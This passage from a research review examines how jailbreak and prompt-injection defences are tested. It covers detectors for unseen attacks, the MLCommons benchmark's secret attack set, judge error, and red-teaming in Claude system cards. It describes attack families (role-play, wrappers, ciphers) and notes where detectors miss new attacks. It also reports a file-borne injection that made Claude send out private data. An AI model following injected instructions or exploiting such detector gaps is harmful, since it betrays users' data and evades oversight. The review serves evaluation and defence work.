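They warn that self-training would perform poorly if an entirely new technique suddenly appeared, and they tested this with GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks missing from the dataset. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, the self-trained detector caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks. The same method had caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the nine months, so a developer who had only the results by date could badly overestimate how well the detector handles new attack types.

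For such cases the researchers propose active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. When an answer seems harmful, a language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt. The system replaces it with ten others, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system treats the original prompt as a jailbreak. The method caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. On the main dataset it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks with 1% false alarms, which is worse than the self-trained detector, but its performance didn't decline over time. Because it acts only after the model has answered, it doesn't stop the first attack, but it finds examples for the next update.

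Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for new attack types without waiting for a harmful answer. Their method takes a stream of attack prompts and checks whether any known attack type explains it. For each known type k, it measures how far a new prompt's activations are from those typical of that type. The value p_k(x) is roughly the share of known examples that are at least as far away, so a small value means that the prompt x doesn't look like type k. The method then combines the last ten prompts:

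C = min over k of [−log p_k(x₁) − … − log p_k(x₁₀)] / 10

For prompts of type k, the average for that type should be about 1. C is the average for the best-matching type, so it is high only if every known type fits badly. The system raises an alarm when C stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. The researchers set this threshold using only known types.

The method detected 45.8% of the unseen attack sources, where a source is one attack method used against one model. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, but an earlier attack can affect its decisions for longer. Adding either version to an existing detector raised the share of originally successful jailbreaks it flagged by 7 to 10 percentage points. These gains are useful, but the method assumes that attacks come from one source at a time and have already been separated from ordinary traffic.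 It also needs 12 prompts from a new source before the old one stops affecting its decision, so an attacker who needs only a few prompts could finish before then.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a higher rate for a similar alarm, which detected real jailbreaks in 17 of 20 test settings, after about 33 steps on average. But the researchers inserted the jailbreaks at a fixed point in an artificial stream, and they caution that this did not test attacks changing naturally over time.

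### How a test result ages

Testing an assistant once before release covers only the attacks that exist at the time. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives an example. By January 2026, Anthropic's defences had gone through more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for almost any harmful request. In February, the UK AI Security Institute developed a new attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The January result was still accurate, but it didn't cover this method.

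Fixed sets of attacks, by contrast, become too easy to resist over time. *JailMeter* ran the same 11 attack methods on 12 models and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within a model family. Newer models may be safer in general, or their developers may have trained them on these particular attacks, which were public. A developer who compares this year's model with last year's on the same public attacks can't distinguish these explanations. Maple and colleagues expect developers to increasingly make their systems refuse prompts with known jailbreak features, which is one reason to keep some test attacks secret.

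Harmless traffic also changes, so a detector's false-alarm rate can drift after release. The rate rose in a similar way when *Beyond AUROC* moved from curated prompts to prompts from real users.

Many assistants get the current date in their system prompt, and changing it can change a test result. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reran 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B. Changing only the date made up to 32% of the successes that the researchers could reproduce fail. Because they had picked prompts that already worked, a new date could only lower the success rate, so the result doesn't show that the model is safer on other dates. In a separate test, detectors that read the model's activations missed 2.4% of harmful prompts under the original date and 3.7% to 4.4% under the dates that most affected the model's answers. A tester who repeats a test months later should therefore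 keep the date in the system prompt fixed, or the changed date, rather than new attacks, may explain some of the difference in results.

### Testing the speed of repair

If new attacks will eventually get through, the speed of repairs matters as well as the system's performance at release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes repair speed in its argument that a hypothetical assistant is safe enough to release. The developer keeps paying people to attack the assistant after release and lets them use any jailbreaks they find online. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed a set limit, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

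The one-month figure is arbitrary, but the paper shows how a developer could check it. In a simulation, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. Risk takes about three months to pass the limit because the simulated attackers need weeks or months of help to cause large-scale harm, so one month is soon enough in this example. The result depends on very uncertain estimates of how many people would try and how long they would persist.

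Clymer and colleagues also explain how to test the repair process itself. Suppose the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours, and a real attacker could use only three answers a day. A tester with a working jailbreak could collect every answer in the test set before the first update, which would make repair look useless. During the test, the developer should therefore update after three successful requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. If successful jailbreaks are too rare to give a reliable result, the developer can make several variations of each one and give them to different testers, to see how many still work as the updates arrive. Peng and colleagues measured something similar with unseen variants.

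Studies use different units to measure how quickly detectors adapt to new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) counts training steps. In its tests, Llama Guard, a widely used detector, caught 72% of plain harmful requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same requests under three disguises. The paper's own detector identifies unfamiliar prompts and trains on them. It reached its best protection against a new attack after a median of two training steps, compared with four for Llama Guard. These counts leave out the time a developer needs to notice an attack, check the update and release it.

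Ming and colleagues' automated system took 16 to 24 hours per threat in a working product, including about two hours of human work, while Sangfor's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, where the models that write the training examples are weak. An update normally goes out only if the new version scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. But staff need at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak type before an update can begin, and the reported hours don't seem to include the time it takes to find them, so an attack that goes unnoticed can stay open for much longer than a day.

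How success is measured matters as much as when it is measured. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a repair to Claude Fable 5, which the company released on June 9, 2026. By June 12 the US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past the model's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access. Before restoring access on July 1, Anthropic trained a new detector that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic found in its tests that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so it considered the bypass minor.

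In the 2024 benchmark's terms, the 99% is a result for a familiar attack, and the extra false alarms count as added refusals. The announcement gives no figure for variants of the technique. In the benchmark, the best defence let through about 16 times as large a share of the original successes on variants as on familiar attacks.

A developer could collect all of these figures before release by running a drill. An outside tester would withhold an attack type, reveal one example of it and time how long the developer takes to repair the model. The tester would then measure over-refusal and the attack success rate on that type, on a variant of it and on a second withheld type. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising such responses before release, though they don't specify this design.

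Peng and colleagues think fast repair suits cases where each failure does little damage or where an attacker needs many answers over a long period. If a single answer can cause serious harm, repair comes too late, because the developer has no example to learn from until an attack has succeeded.

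## The MLCommons benchmark and its undisclosed attacks

A public set of attacks becomes a weaker test once developers can train on it, so MLCommons doesn't disclose which attacks its jailbreak benchmark uses. Maple and colleagues describe version 1.0, from October 2026, which tested eight open-weight systems on harmful requests, both in plain form and under jailbreaks. The secrecy makes it hard to train on the exact test prompts, but developers may already know the attacks, because MLCommons took all of them from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions.

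### Choosing the attacks and requests

MLCommons sorts single-turn jailbreaks by how they get past an assistant's safeguards. Its taxonomy has four families, which divide into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. One category covers role-play and templates, another covers codes and unusual characters, and a third covers wrappers and schemas, which put the request inside a structured format. Each attack counts only under the mechanism it mainly relies on.

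Version 1.0 has twelve attacks, with at least one in every category. Each attack counts under only one mechanism, so at least five of the seventeen mechanisms have no attack in the test. The results leave out the only attack in the content framing and deception category because of a problem with the judge, so they cover eleven attacks in seven categories.

The attacks start from 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. MLCommons took them from the public half of AILuminate, its existing safety benchmark, and filtered them in three steps:

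1. It ran about 12,000 prompts on twelve systems and kept those for which the judge flagged at least two of the twelve responses as unsafe.
2. It ranked the remaining prompts by how many systems had answered safely and kept the top 75 for each hazard.
3. Two people picked 24 of each 75, preferring short, direct requests that would suit many different attacks.

A prompt that never draws an unsafe response may not ask for anything harmful, and if most systems already answer a prompt, an attack can't make them much less safe on it. The filter keeps prompts between these extremes, so the results don't represent harmful requests in general. Every chosen prompt drew unsafe responses from at least 17% of the screening systems, but the tested systems violated the policy on 11.08% of the same prompts. The tested systems may have been safer than the screening systems, and some responses flagged in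 screening were probably mislabeled or one-off failures.

MLCommons left out a twelfth hazard, specialised advice such as legal or medical advice. The policy allows such advice with a disclaimer, and someone who uses a jailbreak would ignore the disclaimer.

### Choosing the settings and systems

Most attacks come in several versions or have adjustable settings. To choose among them, MLCommons used about 15 development prompts that are not in the test and three models (Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B). It tried each attack with a range of documented settings, had people and language models grade the answers, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. Choosing settings on the test prompts would have made the attacks look stronger than they are. But with about 15 prompts, each one accounts for nearly seven percentage points of the success rate, so some of the choices may have been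 due to chance.

The tested systems are popular open-weight models. MLCommons ranked models by recent downloads, split them into "accessible" models of up to 31 billion parameters and "large" ones, and took at most one per company from each class. It selected ten models, but two became unavailable when the hosting company changed its catalogue, leaving three accessible and five large models.

MLCommons meant to exclude any model that had helped to build the attacks, since an attack developed on a model is likely to work unusually well against it. However, one attack used Qwen2.5-7B to write its prompts, and a compressed version of that model is among the three accessible systems. MLCommons noticed this only after running the test, and kept both the model and the attack.

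Maple and colleagues calculate how much this could matter. Let R be the share of Qwen's responses under attack that violate the policy. The affected attack produced about one eleventh of those responses. In the worst case all of them were violations, and removing the attack would lower the rate to

(11R − 1) / 10

which is (1 − R) / 10 below R. If R were 40%, for example, the rate would fall by at most six percentage points. According to Maple and colleagues, the change would not affect Qwen's grade.

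This limit covers only the attack that Qwen helped to write. It doesn't account for MLCommons also choosing the settings of the other attacks partly by how well they worked on Qwen. The other two development models are related to the tested Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but both tested systems did better under attack than on plain requests, so there is no sign that the relationship put them at a disadvantage.

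### The Resilience Gap

An attack success rate includes requests that the system would have answered without any attack. MLCommons therefore tests each system on the plain requests as well and reports the difference:

Resilience Gap = N(plain) − N(attack)

where N is the share of responses that do not violate the policy. Eight systems answering 264 plain requests gave 2,112 responses, and the judge counted 11.08% of them as violations, or 234. Under attack the rate was 18.65%. The non-violating shares are 88.92% and 81.35%, so the gap is 7.57 percentage points.

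The gap alone isn't enough to rank systems. Suppose attacks raise system A's violation rate from 2% to 10% and system B's from 30% to 32%. B has the smaller gap, but its violation rate under attack is more than three times A's. MLCommons therefore bases its jailbreak grade on the violation rate under attack, compared with a reference system's, and uses the gap to show how much of that rate the attacks added.

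The next table gives violation rates in per cent for eight of the eleven hazards.

| Hazard | Plain requests | Under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 |
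| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |

The gaps are largest for violent crimes and weapons, which the systems almost always refused to help with when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues explain that these hazards have the most refusal behaviour for an attack to get around. However, the violation rates for plain requests are based on few responses, and the 1.56% for violent crimes is three violations out of 192.

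The violation rate varied widely by type of attack. Role-play and templates led to violations 35.7% of the time on average, and wrappers and schemas 32.8%. The rates for codes and unusual characters, direct orders to ignore the rules, and both categories of small changes to the wording were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. These were hardly above the rate for plain requests, so a tester who used only those four categories would have found almost no gap.

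The rate for coded requests may be low only because some systems couldn't read the code, in which case a more capable successor might comply.

### Systems that did better under attack

The three accessible systems had an average gap of about 21 points. The overall average was 7.57, so the five large systems must have averaged slightly below zero. Three of the large systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they violated the policy less often under attack. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points.

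The evidence that large models resist jailbreaks and small ones don't is weak. The overlap may have worsened the result of one of the three small systems, Qwen2.5-7B. That model also dates from 2024, so its age may matter as much as its size. Maple and colleagues call the difference preliminary.

The negative gaps are new, since in version 0.5 of the benchmark, from 2025, MLCommons found that none of 39 systems scored as well under attack as on plain requests. The average gap for text systems in that version was 19.8 points. The fall to 7.57 points does not measure progress, because the two versions differ in their systems, requests, attacks and judges.

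Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps. A system may misunderstand the disguised request and give a harmless answer. The judge may fail to understand a disguised answer and mark it as safe. Or the system may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse because of it. The results don't show which of these happened.

A model that refuses a prompt because of its form may also refuse harmless requests in that form, just as the detectors flagged most harmless prompts written in code. The MLCommons benchmark can't detect this because it has no harmless requests. Maple and colleagues advise reading its scores together with a system's capability scores. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that counts whether models answer harmless requests, though it too tests refusals against "common adversarial techniques".

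Applying the same attacks to harmless requests would help to separate the explanations. A system that refuses these requests is reacting to the form of the attack. One that answers with nonsense probably can't decode the disguise. One that answers the harmless requests properly and refuses the harmful ones can decode the disguise and detect the harm. Maple and colleagues say they may test refusals triggered by the form of a jailbreak separately in future.

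### How much of the gap could be judge error

The judge combines several language models. It first checks for a refusal and decodes any coded answer, then gives two scores from 0 to 2. The first measures how far the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the second measures how much practical help it gives. For nine of the eleven hazards, a 2 on either score is a violation. For privacy and sexual content, only the second score counts. Under either rule, an answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it is a violation.

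To measure the judge's errors, MLCommons had people label 859 responses. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses and mostly agreed on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, but they agreed less on the two scores behind it (0.54 and 0.63). A single reviewer labelled the remaining responses. The judge's verdicts disagreed with these labels on 16.4% of violating responses and 37.9% of safe ones.

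The judge can't have wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers across the whole benchmark. With that error rate, and an even larger share of violating answers flagged, it would have produced a violation rate of at least 37.9% however well the systems behaved, but the reported rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled responses must have been harder to judge than most, and the judge's error rate on the benchmark itself is unknown.

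This matters because answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge than answers to plain requests, so false alarms may be more common under attack. If v is the true violation rate, the judge reports

s × v + f × (1 − v)

where s is the share of violations it catches and f is the share of safe answers it flags. Suppose it catches 83.6% of violations throughout and flags 5% of safe answers to plain requests. The true rate for plain requests is then 7.7%. If it also flags 5% of safe answers under attack, the true rate there is 17.4% and the gap is nearly 10 points. If it flags 12%, the true rate is 9.3% and the gap is less than two points. The 5% and 12% are invented, but nothing in the published error rates rules them out.

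False alarms could also help explain why the hazards' rates are so similar under attack, where they range over only eight points, compared with about 19 without attacks. If the judge flagged around 12% of safe answers whatever the subject, no hazard could have a reported rate much below that.

Comparing each system with a reference removes errors that affect all systems equally, but not errors that depend on an answer's length or format, which can differ between systems. MLCommons also added two attacks after it had collected the labelled responses. These attack types were new to the judge, and the published error rates don't cover them.

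### Secret from developers or new to them

MLCommons withholds the names of the attacks, the altered prompts, the code that produces them and the list matching attacks to requests. It also withholds the models and instructions that make up the judge. It publishes the taxonomy, the scoring rules, the judge's measured error rates and the pooled results.

Secrecy prevents developers from training a model to refuse the exact test prompts, which would raise its score without making it more robust, or tuning its answers to the judge's weaknesses. It also keeps working attacks away from people who would misuse them, which matters most for open-weight models because nobody can update every copy.

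Prompts can also leak during the test, because the company that runs a closed model receives everything a tester sends it. Partly for this reason, version 1.0 covers only open-weight models, where MLCommons can control who keeps the data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for new models, also keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data.

Keeping the prompts secret holds out individual attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that any type of attack is held out. Developers can read the same papers and forum posts as MLCommons, and the public taxonomy lists the seventeen mechanisms to look for. A developer who trained on several known attacks for each mechanism would have prepared for most or all of the benchmark without seeing any of its prompts. Maple and colleagues write that the benchmark evaluates known classes of jailbreak and that MLCommons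 doesn't develop new ones. The MLCommons paper on version 0.5 called its attacks "public (widely shared and known)".

A low violation rate can therefore mean that a system resists disguised requests in general, or that its developer trained it on these types of disguise. The benchmark's ranking does not separate the two. Someone who wants to predict how the system will handle a new attack needs to know which is true. The difference hardly matters to a customer worried about jailbreaks already in circulation, because the system resists them in either case.

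The plain requests are less secret than the attacks. MLCommons hasn't said which 264 it chose, but they all come from the public half of AILuminate, and a developer could train on all of it. That would probably lower violations on both plain and attacked requests, and the gap between the two could grow or shrink depending on which fell more. MLCommons plans to take future requests from the private half.

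Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) also use requests from AILuminate, but with attacks that are unfamiliar rather than secret. Their *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* rewrites harmful tasks in literary and other humanities styles to test whether models still refuse when a request doesn't look like a typical harmful prompt. This is closer to testing on a new type of attack, at least until developers start training on such prompts.

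### Checking a test that outsiders can't see

Outside researchers can't repeat a test that uses undisclosed attacks, or confirm that MLCommons carried out each attack properly. MLCommons couldn't reproduce the published success rates of some attacks. It gives plausible reasons, such as newer models and different definitions of success, but outsiders can't rule out a mistake in the code without knowing which attacks these were. MLCommons also replaced badly formed prompts with prompts from another attack in the same category, and outsiders can't see how often this happened. Outsiders know about the Qwen overlap only because MLCommons found and reported it.

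MLCommons also gives only an overall grade and gap for each system. It reports hazards and attack categories as averages over all eight systems, so a reader can't tell, for example, whether Gemma 4 31B resists role-play better than coded requests. MLCommons says it will publish such detail when it can give margins of error that include the judge's mistakes.

So that its results can be checked, MLCommons keeps the full record, including the attacks, prompts, responses, human labels and scores, and lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine it under agreed conditions. An auditor could rerun an attack, reread the answers that the judge flagged, or look for further overlaps like the one with Qwen. Maple and colleagues report one such review so far, in which a member organisation examined the attack implementations. That review is useful, but a member is less independent than an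 outside auditor, and MLCommons decides who gets access.

Controlled access could also help identify which types of attack in the benchmark are new to a given system, which secrecy alone can't do. An auditor bound to confidentiality could compare the benchmark's attacks with those the developer used in training and report results for the new types separately. The developer wouldn't learn the test attacks, and MLCommons wouldn't need to see the training data. Maple and colleagues don't propose this, and it would work only if developers kept good records.

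### Replacing the prompts

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) deal with leakage by making a test that is easy to replace. They take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and run known attack methods on four small open models to produce a large pool of attack prompts. They then select 500 of these, for example the prompts that succeeded against the most models. Every system under test gets the same 500 prompts. When the set leaks or becomes too easy, a tester can rerun the procedure with any new attacks or models added.

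They used four attack methods for single prompts and four for conversations. The best set of single prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against ten models not used to build it. A random sample of 500 prompts from the same pool succeeded 53.1% of the time, and plain HarmBench requests 18.4%. Selecting prompts purely by success left more than a fifth of the 200 requests with no prompt. A version that kept at least one prompt for every request still succeeded 80.3% of the time.

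A replacement set is only useful if it gives similar results. When the researchers built a new set with none of the original prompts, its ranking of the ten models had a correlation of 0.822 with the original ranking, which means that four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. Rankings also changed little when they built a set without using one family of models.

This shows that one set can replace another when neither has leaked. To show that replacement also corrects for leakage, researchers would have to train a model on the first set and check whether its advantage disappears on the second. The advantage probably would disappear if the model had only memorised prompts, but much of it would remain if the model had learned the attack methods, because the new prompts come from the same methods. Replacing the prompts therefore has the same limit as keeping them secret, unless the tester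 also adds attack types that developers don't know.

The selection also favours certain attacks. A prompt has to work on several small models to be included, and Zhang and colleagues used only methods that produce readable text. Ciphers, which transferred poorly between models in the research on shared representations, would have little chance of being selected.

Zhang and colleagues write that every model they evaluated had an attack success rate above 60%, but one of their tables lists Llama-3-8B-RR, a specially hardened model, at 7.0% and ranks it safest. This model appears to use RR, the defence that people broke on 51.7% of requests in the study by Li and colleagues. Replacement sets built with the same automated methods would probably have missed that weakness, no matter how many were used.

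### Measuring the effect of leaked requests

*SoK* directly tested how much leakage raises a score. Newer models resist attacks on HarmBench requests better than older ones, but this may be because they trained on HarmBench, which has been public since early 2024.

The researchers first wrote new harmful requests with minimal overlap with HarmBench and applied the same 13 attack methods to them. On HarmBench, the attacks succeeded on average 60.0% of the time against two older models and 19.8% against two newer ones, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the new requests, they succeeded 58.7% and 22.8% of the time. The gap between the older and newer models shrank only from 40.2 to 36.0 points, so *SoK* concludes that leaked requests explain little of the improvement.

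That comparison uses two of the most robust newer models. The published figures for all the models tested on both sets, four older and five newer, are less reassuring. The average success rates for the older and newer groups differ by about 15 points on HarmBench and about six on the new requests. The older models did better on the new requests than on HarmBench and the newer models did slightly worse, as expected if the newer ones had trained on HarmBench. The two sets of requests may differ in other ways, but exposure to HarmBench could account for more of the improvement than *SoK* allows.

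In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately trained the two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench. Average attack success fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench, to 32.1%, and by 26.1 points on the new requests. The newer models' rate on HarmBench was still lower, at 19.8%, which *SoK* takes as evidence that they have learned more than the leaked requests.

Those averages probably contain an error. The published results for the trained Mistral on HarmBench and the trained Qwen on the new requests are identical for all 13 attacks, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The other two sets of results look sound. Qwen's average on HarmBench fell from 56.4% to 36.0%, and Mistral's on the new requests fell from 55.2% to 37.1%. Training on the leaked requests therefore probably helped with requests outside the training set, although by less than the published averages suggest.

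Qwen2.5 is also a doubtful choice for a model that had never been trained on HarmBench. *SoK* describes it as released before HarmBench, but the technical report cited for the model dates from December 2024. If Qwen2.5 had already been trained on HarmBench, further training on it would have less effect than on an unexposed model.

The main lesson for MLCommons is that it needs to keep its plain requests undisclosed, as well as its attacks. Training on HarmBench's public requests lowered the success of jailbreaks by around 20 points, and the requests in version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark are also public.

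These experiments exposed the models to harmful requests but not to particular attack types. Researchers could use the same design to answer the harder question about undisclosed attacks by training a model on known examples of six of the 13 attack methods, then testing it with new requests on all 13. If attack success fell much further on the six than on the other seven, a secret test made up of known attack types would overstate how well a prepared system handles new types, roughly by the difference between the two drops.

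## What developers and outside testers report before release

When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model. A card can cover attacks that no public benchmark contains, because developers can pay people to invent attacks and give them access to the model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes several such tests in detail. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is open to everyone and has extra detectors for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors, released in November.

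### Six tests of one model

The first four tests below come from the card's chapter on cybersecurity, and the last two concern prompt injection.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Adapts to Fable 5.1? | Attempts | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | A model without safeguards, told to act as a human tester | Yes | 400 calls | On | About as robust as Fable 5 |
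| Trajectory Labs | People | Yes | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | On | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | People and automated prompts | Not stated | Over 6,700 prompts | On | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, questions in chat | Shade, an attacker model trained on many strategies | Yes | Not stated | On | Useful answers to 2 of 200 questions |
| Gray Swan, fixed injections | 1,804 attacks from public competitions | No | 1, 10 or 15 | Standard detectors, none for injections | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% success |
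| Injections in coding and computer use | Adaptive attackers, including Shade | Yes | "Many" per scenario | With and without injection detectors | No worse than Fable 5 |

For the first five tests, Anthropic doesn't say which attack types it had trained the model or its detectors to resist. Readers therefore can't tell whether any type was held out, and some probably weren't. Gray Swan, a security firm, built the set of fixed injections with the British and American government institutes and several model developers, so the developers may know what kinds of attack it contains.

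Anthropic's attacker is a good example of an adaptive test. It is told when a detector has blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it, which avoids most of the problems with using judges. Anthropic had removed two tasks and added seven since its previous report, so it reran the older models on the new set of tasks instead of reusing their scores. It also ran every model eight times to narrow the margins of error.

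The Trajectory Labs result depends on what counts as a success. The testers reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one consisted of finding and repairing a vulnerability, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that the policy allows individually. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, each time with help from a second, less capable model. The number of successes is therefore zero if Fable 5.1 has to produce the exploit by itself, four if it only has to contribute to one, and ten if any way around the safeguards counts. Anthropic reports the first count and explains the rest. It says it expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable's help, but it doesn't report a test of this.

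The card also states that Anthropic has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Anthropic grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Its example of a critical jailbreak is serious on all four counts. A jailbreak that worked every time on a single task could be graded well below critical, so the statement doesn't imply a low attack success rate. Anthropic doesn't expect its detectors to be perfectly robust.

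### Why a new model looks good on old attacks

Gray Swan took its fixed injections from competitions in which people attacked particular models. It removed duplicates and kept the attacks that worked across many models. According to Anthropic, models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because entrants tailored their attacks to those models. The card leaves those models out to make the comparison fairer.

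Excluding the models that attackers had already targeted makes the comparison fairer, but every remaining model has the advantage of never having been a target. The excluded models score badly because attackers had practised on them, and attackers can do the same with Fable 5.1 as soon as it is public. The attack success rate against it, 1.0% after 15 attempts, may then rise. Those 15 attempts also come from a fixed list, and an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

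Anthropic's test of web browsing has a similar limit, because it uses attacks first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, although some still succeed against newer models without additional safeguards. Anthropic warns in the card that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", so it lets attackers optimise directly against the test scenarios for coding and computer use. It calls this threat model deliberately permissive, since a real attacker wouldn't know the exact deployment and would risk detection with every attempt.

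The average also combines settings with very different results. After 15 attempts, the fixed injections succeeded 4.1% of the time when Fable 5.1 was operating a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it was using other tools. A customer who only wants the model to operate a computer should expect a success rate about four times the published average.

### A weakness in pasted text

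Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) locates the weakness in text that users paste in themselves and says that resistance to instructions in web pages and tools improved. The safety summary in Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), says that the model is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, without mentioning the exception in that sentence.

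Developers train models to follow what the user says, and pasted text arrives in the user's message. That may be why better resistance to attacks in web pages did not carry over to pasted text, though this is a guess. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, resistance to injections in search results did carry over to other tools, but the search results and the other tools' output both came from outside the user's message. A developer who withholds some types of attack for testing would do well to withhold some of the places where attacks appear too, since an old attack in a new place can be as unfamiliar to the model as a new attack.

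A product can also have a weakness that tests of its other parts don't touch. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of prompt injection attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser with its improved safeguards. The security firm PromptArmor attacked a different product, Claude Cowork, through a file in a folder that the user had connected. VentureBeat reports that the attack made Claude send out private data, first with a Claude Haiku model and then with Opus 4.5. Nobody could have predicted the Cowork result from the browser result, but the two don't conflict, because one successful attack doesn't show how often such attacks work.

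### Paying people to invent attacks

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, from early 2025, describes what is still the best-documented case of outsiders inventing attacks on an unreleased defence. The defence added two detectors to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it called a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of each. It also had the examples translated and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks.

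Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype using any method they liked. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none of them found one.

This comes closer to testing unknown attacks than any fixed set does, because participants chose the attacks and could try entire types that Anthropic's staff had overlooked. However, hours are a poor measure of variety, since the 183 people may have spent most of their time on the same few ideas from the same forums. Under the strict definition of success, a method that drew answers to several of the ten questions still counted as a failure. That definition suits Anthropic's main worry, an attacker who needs help with every step of making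 a weapon, but it gives a much lower count than an ordinary attack success rate would.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical. Anthropic built an improved version and tested it on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when Claude had no detectors. This version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were against the prototype, so their result and the low over-refusal rate describe two different systems.

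In February 2025, Anthropic put a demonstration of a more practical version online for a week for people to attack. It had eight levels, with one question each, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. This shows that two months without a success against one version is little guarantee that the next will resist attack. It doesn't prove that the change which reduced over-refusal also weakened the defence, because the two tests used different questions and participants.

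### What governments and other outsiders test

The UK AI Security Institute tests some models before release, by agreement with their developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the institute says it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also reports that the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

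Time to a first success has an advantage over an attack success rate because it doesn't depend on a predefined list of attacks, so testers can combine old types or invent new ones. However, it depends on the testers' skill, and the same experts may be faster on the next model because of what they learned on the last. It also doesn't show how many other jailbreaks they would have found with more time.

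The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a comparison of old and new attacks in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff ran a public prompt injection test on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the test's strongest attack succeeded 11% of the time. With British colleagues, they then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on others, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The public test therefore understated the model's vulnerability, although part of the increase comes from developing the attacks against this particular model and not from new types of attack.

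Outside testers named in a release announcement may have tested something other than resistance to new attacks. Anthropic names Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, as external evaluators for Opus 5.5. In the earlier card for Fable 5.1, METR's findings supported Anthropic's assessment of how far the model could speed up AI research, which has little to do with jailbreaks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the UK institute's testing under the alignment chapter of the latest Anthropic card, which mainly covers what the model does of its own accord.

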